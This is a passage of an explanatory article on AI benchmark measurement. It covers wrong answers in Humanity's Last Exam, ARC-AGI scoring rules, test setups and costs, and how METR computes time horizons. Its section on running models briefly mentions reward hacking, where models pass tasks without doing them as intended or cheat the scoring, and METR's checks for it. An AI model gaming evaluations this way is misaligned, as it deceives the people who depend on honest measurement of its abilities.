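Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 40 of them have a wrong answer in the key. The models are marked wrong on all 40, and they also fail 160 of the 960 sound questions. The filter keeps these 200 questions, about the same share as HLE's did, and the proportion with wrong answers rises from 4 to 20 per cent. Only careful human checking can bring that proportion down. HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, but they did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

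In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos's summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

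One exam question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid at room temperature. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online discussion of the audit, Metacelsus took this as a sign that contributors had aimed for "gotchas" instead of deep questions. The prize money and the filter both rewarded that approach.

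The organisers responded with their own review of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the official answers. Counting every question on which at least one expert disagreed raised the figure to 25 per cent, close to FutureHouse's. The organisers argued that one reviewer can easily miss a decisive fact, such as a finding in a decades-old paper, and that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm. They also pointed out that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible of the options given.

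These objections to the 30 per cent figure are reasonable, since an answer can be right without published support. But FutureHouse counted answers that published evidence contradicted, and put the doubtful ones in a separate group. Even a true answer is also a poor basis for scoring models if outsiders cannot check it.

The audit covered only 321 of the exam's 2,500 questions, about an eighth. Thirty per cent of 321 is about 96 questions, or 4 per cent of the exam, so the audit does not show that 30 per cent of HLE is wrong. The organisers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4 per cent for the whole public set, after having students from leading American universities work through samples of 200 questions. They consider this rate normal for well-known benchmarks, but it is more than twice the error rate of about 6.5 per cent that Lee gives for MMLU.

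If all those disputed answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85 per cent, only about 11 points above Fable 5.2. If experts would eventually accept many of those answers, the ceiling is higher. As with ImageNet, a plateau near that ceiling would be weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

### HLE-Diamond is a different test

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68 per cent on this version. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 67.7 per cent with tools on the original exam.

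The two numbers are not interchangeable, so Diamond scores can't simply continue the old line. Removing wrong answers raises scores without any change in the models. If a model solves 70 per cent of sound questions and 15 per cent of the old answer key is wrong, it will score about 60 per cent on the old exam and 70 on a clean one of equal difficulty. Dropping easy questions would lower scores. The two figures for Opus 5.5 also come from different testers with different setups, so the effects of the changed questions and the changed setup may have cancelled out.

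A chart maker who wants to connect the two versions needs several models, weak and strong, tested on both under the same conditions. One model's pair of scores is not enough, because the gap between the versions may differ for weak and strong models. Until such results exist, HLE-Diamond should have its own line, starting with the first models tested on it.

### No human score behind the title

Neither version of the exam's paper reports a human score, but some articles give one. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, writes that human experts still outscore the best AI on HLE by more than 40 points. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent, so those experts would need to score over 114 per cent. Voss gives 46.9 per cent as the best score without tools. To beat that by 40 points, the experts would need about 87 per cent, which is still above the maximum score implied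 by the organisers' own estimate of disputed answers.

A human line on an HLE chart could be almost anywhere, depending on whose score it shows. The contributors as a group would score 100 per cent because they wrote the official answers. Any one of them would probably score very low, because few people can both compute with abstract algebra and read Palmyrene script. The audits do not provide a human baseline either, because the students discussed disputed questions with the authors until they agreed. A useful baseline would come from testing specialists on questions that other people wrote in their field, and reporting each field separately.

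Phan and colleagues suggested that HLE might be the last academic exam that models need, though far from the last benchmark. In *Nature*, they wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Even the claim about expert-level performance depends on a comparison with experts that they have not published. Models do now answer most of a large set of specialist questions that 2024 models almost always got wrong.

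## ARC-AGI scores, test setups and cost per task

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out the rules of a puzzle it has not seen before. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, they require hardly any specialist knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Leading models scored below 1 per cent on the third version when it opened. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with one test setup and 70.3 per cent with another.

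### Coloured grids and games without instructions

In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer that change and apply it to a new grid. In a simple version 1 puzzle, the first grid might contain several green outlines on a black background. In the second, the cells inside every closed outline have turned yellow, while those inside outlines with a gap are still black.

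Version 2 keeps the format but combines several rules in one task. For example, a strip along the edge might pair each shape with a colour. The solver would have to recolour the other shapes to match, then slide each one towards the side that has its new colour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for a version 1 task and about 300 seconds for a version 2 task.

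ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and the grid changes in response. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Players aren't told this or the goal, and have to work out both by acting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition.

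### What "100 per cent solvable" means

The human figure for the private tasks of version 1 comes from two people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they scored 97 and 98 per cent and together solved every task.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) spread all 800 public tasks among 1,729 people. The average score was 76.2 per cent on the easier 400 tasks and 64.2 per cent on the harder 400, although 790 of the 800 tasks were each solved by at least one person. An earlier estimate of 83.8 per cent came from only 40 of the easier tasks.

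For version 2, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people. Between two and ten of them tried each task, and the foundation kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports an average score of about 60 per cent.

A panel can easily reach 100 per cent under a rule that passes any task solved by at least two people. If ten people try a task and each has a 60 per cent chance of solving it, the task will pass 99.8 per cent of the time. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it will still pass 85 per cent of the time. The foundation then drops or revises the tasks that fail, so the final figure is always 100 per cent.

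The same rule applies to version 3. About ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten testers completed the game r11l, but only two of 14 completed bp35. Across all the games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

| Version | People tested | Panel figure | Average person |
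|---|---|---|---|
| 1, private tasks | 2 | 100% between them | 97% and 98% |
| 1, public tasks | 1,729 | 99% solved by at least one | 76% (easier set), 64% (harder set) |
| 2 | More than 400 | 100% solved by at least two | About 60% |
| 3, public games | More than 450 for all games | 100% solved by at least two | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It is higher than 42 per cent because the official score gives credit for completing some of the levels. OpenAI benefits from a low human line, but the foundation's own counts make an average near that figure plausible. The private games are harder for both people and AI, so the human average on them is probably lower.

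### How version 3 scores efficiency

The version 3 score depends on the number of moves as well as on the levels completed. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. Reasoning does not count as an action. The formula is:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model scores 100 per cent if it takes 10 actions, 25 per cent if it takes 20 and 4 per cent if it takes 50. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has one-fifteenth of the weight and the last has a third. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

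A model that plays the first four of five levels at human pace and then fails will score 67 per cent for the game, while a model that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people will score 25 per cent. The lower score reflects the second model's extra actions, not the share of the game it solved.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, an online comment on the paper, called the contrast between humans at 100 per cent and AI below 1 "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Part of the complaint is fair. Testers who never finished a level do not count towards its baseline, so the 100 per cent line represents a typical successful player, repeated on every level of every game. The average tester was far below it.

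The penalty for slow play can't explain the low launch scores, however, because even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed most of the test in the foundation's setup. The foundation stops a model at five times the human number of actions, so every completed level earns at least 4 per cent of its full score. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent overall, so the levels it completed carried at most an eighth of the total weight.

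momom2 also objected that the scale cannot show superhuman play, and later results bear this out. In one run, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Its score was 98.6 per cent. A model that played twice as efficiently again could gain at most 1.4 points.

### Cost per task as a second axis

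ARC Prize's best-known chart plots score on the vertical axis against cost per task on the horizontal axis, and it has no dates. Each line connects one model's results at different levels of reasoning. ARC Prize explains in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

OpenAI's o3 is an early example of a model with several points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, from December 2024, reports that it scored 75.7 per cent on version 1 within the foundation's $10,000 limit for a full test, and 87.5 per cent, with roughly half the error rate, at a much higher cost. The second run used about 172 times as much computing as the first, with 1,024 attempts at each task, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

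The cost figures were also uncertain. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives $6,677 for the cheaper configuration on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The expensive configuration, at 172 times that rate, would have cost about $2,900 per puzzle. A few months later, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported a new estimate of around $200 per puzzle for the cheaper configuration, based on the prices of another OpenAI model. That implies about $34,000 per puzzle for the expensive one. Without a new test run, both points moved right on the cost axis by a factor of about 12.

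The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in 2025 scored lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the preview. The Decoder reported 41 per cent at low computing effort and 53 per cent at medium. A chart maker could therefore plot "o3 on ARC-AGI-1" at 41, 53, 75.7 or 87.5 per cent, where the two higher figures are the preview's.

A lower-scoring result can still be important if it costs less per task. In December 2025, the best verified commercial model on version 2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize. The winner of that year's competition scored 24 per cent, but at $0.20 a task. A chart of record scores by date would leave out the cheaper system.

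Running a model at a higher reasoning effort does not always cost more. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort, using both its standard setup and one adapted to OpenAI's models. The table gives the score and total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
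| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard setup, the best score also cost the least to achieve. A likely reason is that a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move costs money. With the adapted setup, the six scores are so close that their order may be largely due to chance. The published record of 99.9 per cent is the highest of the six, so it is biased towards lucky runs, as any frontier line is.

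At these prices, the two record runs cost about $475 and $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. It also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The comparison with people therefore depends on whether the human cost includes wages or only energy.

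### The standard and adapted setups

The standard setup gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. After each move, the model receives the new grid as text and the notes it has chosen to write down. The setup discards the hidden reasoning that the model produces before each reply. According to OpenAI, the setup also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters.

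The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. It also summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them, a method OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. In July 2026 it tested them on the public games with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output as before.

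ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation started publishing scores both with and without those settings. The news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores, which the foundation released on 4 December.

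| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* had put Claude Fable 5.2's score at 79 per cent. Anthropic's model leads on the standard setup with either figure, and OpenAI's model holds the record on the adapted setup.

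A common setup is meant to ensure that a difference between two scores comes from the models. If each company chooses its own software, a reader can't tell how much of a lead comes from the model and how much from the software. ARC Prize also says that a future AGI should be able to manage with the minimal setup. The standard scores are still useful for comparing models that score almost the same on the adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 7.6 points on the standard setup but by only 0.1 on the adapted one, where the predecessor was already close to the maximum score.

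OpenAI argues that a test always measures the model and its settings together, so the settings should match those in real use. The human testers could remember their thinking from the previous move, and the standard setup takes that ability away from a model trained to rely on it. A common setup can also suit some companies' models better than others. The adapted score is the better guide for a customer who wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because the two features are general and any developer can switch them on. The standard score is better for ranking companies, although it may understate what some of the models can do.

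OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent score. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives too much credit to the test setup, or "harness". GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two features in July but scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, so most of the difference between that and 99.9 per cent must come from the newer model.

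Setups built specially for these games can score very high on the public ones. The foundation published a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that results on them prove little. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. Their best result, 98.98 per cent, used two Claude models. If the first scored below 80 on a game, the second played it too, and the higher score counted.

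Such software may fail on games its builders have not seen. In early tests with Claude Opus 4.6, a setup from Duke University raised the score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent but left it at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that specially built setups do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The 2026 competition weakens that conclusion, because Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent on hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model, a single graphics processor and nine hours of running time.

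The form in which a model receives the game may matter as well. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rewrote five of the public games so that short strings of text replaced the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the official test, completed every level of all five. The rewritten games were only approximate copies, and completing them did not require human efficiency, so the two results are not directly comparable. They do suggest that part of the difficulty at launch lay in reading a large grid and reasoning about space, as well as in discovering unknown rules. The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle, and points out that the Duke setup succeeded with the same grids. But that setup let the model analyse its past observations with code, which may have made the grids much easier to read. (Test software also affects METR's time horizon, the subject of the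 next section.)

### A new version and a new start near zero

The foundation designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low initial scores are intended, as they were for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024), 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| 2 (March 2025) | 0% (GPT-4.5), under 3% (released o3) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025), 91.25% (competition winner, 2026) |
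| 3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.2% standard (Claude Fable 5.2), 100% adapted (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

A chart that always used the newest version of ARC-AGI would fall from 87.5 per cent in December 2024 to almost zero in March 2025. It would then climb to 37.6 per cent, fall to 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and reach 100 per cent in November. Both falls would come from the switch to a new version, not from AI getting worse. The same released version of o3 scored 53 per cent on version 1 and under 3 per cent on version 2.

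In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, one commenter used the 3 per cent score as evidence that AGI was not close and advised readers to watch the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress. The winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 has since risen from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Systems in the competition must run offline on limited hardware, so unlimited spending does not explain the rise.

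ARC-AGI scores may partly reflect familiarity with the format. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on version 2, the model used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation took this as a sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private tasks are no longer very new to them. The colour code is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC puzzles before, but not of how much this raised its score. For version 3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

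Even the low starting scores on version 3 depend on which systems a chart includes. In a preview contest in August 2025, a small, purpose-built neural network scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games, largely by informed trial and error. Seven months later, general-purpose models with the standard setup scored below 1 per cent on a larger set of games.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If GPT-6.2 Astra takes that test, its score could fall from 100 per cent to near zero without any change in the model.

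## How METR's time horizon is measured

When a new version of ARC-AGI replaces an old one, the leading models' scores fall to nearly zero and the chart has to start again. In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure that puts very weak and very strong models on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them, then estimates the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of about 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of about 12 hours. METR's chart plots these horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates.

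The hours on the chart's vertical axis measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not how long an AI system can work by itself, as many readers assume. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes, or fail it after five minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they look up less information and often write a program in one go. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review blamed the complexity of the chart's measures for frequent misreadings.

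### Choosing the tasks

The first version of the test had 170 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time per task | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a programmer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering |

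One of the shortest tasks, which takes people about 3 seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the solver gets example files in two data formats, works out the conversion rules and writes a program to apply them. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

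A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI looked for tasks that models would fail. HCAST's makers aimed for realistic tasks instead of the hardest possible ones. SWAA's writers saw no model's answers while they worked, and they dropped 5 of their 71 draft tasks because more than one person had failed them. METR's tasks may still be selected partly for being hard for models. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, listing its limitations for METR, says that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or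 two.

Most SWAA tasks take people between 2 and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so estimates of horizons between 15 seconds and four minutes depend on few tasks.

### Timing skilled people

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the models. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web application, because the usual software would have added several seconds to tasks that take only two or three. In all, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

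If several people complete a task, its rating is the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times vary by ratios more than by fixed amounts, and because it predicted the models' success better. Ordinary averages would have made the ratings about 25 per cent longer.

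RE-Bench needed a different rule because people had eight hours to get the best result they could on each task. Every RE-Bench task is therefore rated at eight hours. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The contractors knew how to program, but they did not know the particular project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who maintains the software already knows where things are and what has gone wrong before, so METR's times probably exceed what that engineer would need. METR tested this on a few real problems from its own code:

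| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes (solution needed changes) |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes (solution needed small improvements) |

The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. Problem 11 required only simple comments in ten files, yet the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. They would be expected to complete most tasks that take five minutes, as this one took a maintainer, but not most that take 93 minutes, as it took a contractor. Four comparisons are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the gap is so large that a two-hour horizon clearly doesn't mean two hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

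Part of the extra time goes to reading the instructions and learning how to submit an answer. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on these steps. But METR's contractors may be more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the ratings, although the best engineers at AI companies would be faster still.

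The way human task times are estimated can also change the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, using existing estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. When METR's contractors did four tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Using the estimated times, one version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes, compared with 8.6 on METR's own tasks, while OpenAI's later model o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes, compared with 39. The doubling time was about 70 days, half the doubling time on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too short mainly for the easy tasks, which would have lowered the weaker models' horizons and made the trend steeper.

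### Failed attempts and estimated times

In the first version, people made about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks, and METR used only the times of the 286 that succeeded. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, the task's rating is two hours.

METR left out the failures because they could reflect things other than how hard a task is for a machine. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others stopped for no clear reason. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or to give up on a hard task and move to one where they expected to earn more. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes ratings too short, especially for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. This makes the models' horizons too short as well.

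*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated that taking the failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

METR also applied its method to the contractors, treating them as if they were a model, and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours. One might expect about eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low, for the reasons above. A human line at 1.5 hours on a chart would therefore mostly show when contractors found it worthwhile to give up.

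Some tasks have no measured human time, because nobody tried them or nobody succeeded under test conditions. For 21 HCAST tasks in the first version of the test, researchers estimated the time, partly from informed trial runs and similar tasks. Estimates are more common for long tasks. Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only 5 of them have measured human times.

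METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares human attempts with researchers' estimates as measures of task length. About 80 per cent of single human attempts are within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of four, so a task estimated at 12 hours could easily be a three-hour task.

### Running the models

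METR connects each model to a test setup that lets it run commands and programs, then adjusts the setup using a small group of practice tasks. In the original study, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. It now runs each model six times per task, which comes to well over 1,000 runs per model across 228 tasks.

METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets a threshold that represents human performance. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. METR also checks whether the model ran out of its token budget.

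Kwa and colleagues tuned the setup more for some models than for others. They spent two to three weeks of engineering time each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made only minor changes for the rest. They regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do. GPT-2 could not use the setup at all, so they assigned it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. The more capable GPT-3 had also scored zero on these tasks.

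### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, METR now has a success rate on every task and a human time for every task. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100 per cent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The fit picks the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. Each task in a group of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so 16 nearly identical puzzles together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

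The log-odds of success are β(ln h − ln t), which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of task length. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.69β. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and its log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling. Then β is about 0.87.

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
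| 48 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. The log-odds are zero at the model's 50% horizon of four hours and rise by 0.6 each time the task length halves, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or 2.3 halvings. Four hours halved 2.3 times is about 48 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon. The general formula for a success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(ln 2/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the rise in log-odds per halving. In the original study, the 80% horizons were also four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

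A 50 per cent success rate can describe very different patterns of success. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which third a task belonged to could predict the result much better than the curve does.

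The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is about 71 seconds in the example. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. According to the list of limitations, measuring one properly would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

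Because one curve has to fit all the tasks, results on easy tasks can change the horizon for hard ones. In an experiment with the data for Claude Opus 4.6, METR changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. It therefore helps to look at both figures when comparing two models with similar 50% horizons.

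METR gives each horizon a 95 per cent confidence interval. To calculate it, METR randomly samples its task groups, allowing repeats, then samples tasks within those groups and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. The intervals are wide mainly because tasks that take humans the same time vary greatly in how hard they are for models. A selection of tasks that happened to be easier for models would raise every model's horizon, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest.

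### What changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1

For version 1.1, METR measured some of the same models again with a different set of tasks, and comparing the results helps show how much the measured horizon depends on the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for some of the models.

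| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models had not changed, but in version 1.1 the older ones looked weaker and the newer ones stronger. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the November 2023 GPT-4's in version 1.0, and 59 times as long in version 1.1. The two models came out about 640 days apart, so based on these two alone, the horizon doubled every 159 days in version 1.0 and every 109 days in version 1.1.

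The trend fitted to all the models changed in the same direction:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new long-run figure is not fully independent of the old one, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and both trends use the old estimates for these models. With those early points unchanged, lower estimates in the middle of the period and higher ones at the end can bend the trend line without changing its average slope much. METR did find that a straight line fitted the new points slightly less well.

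The new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in version 1.1 were also in version 1.0. Changing only some of the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

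Anyone quoting "the" doubling time should therefore give the version and the starting year. Newsroom America, for example, reports that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original paper gives seven months for the whole period since 2019, while four months is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. (Whether the trend has really become steeper is a question for the next section.)

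At the same time, METR switched its test software from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran several models on both systems. The table again gives horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
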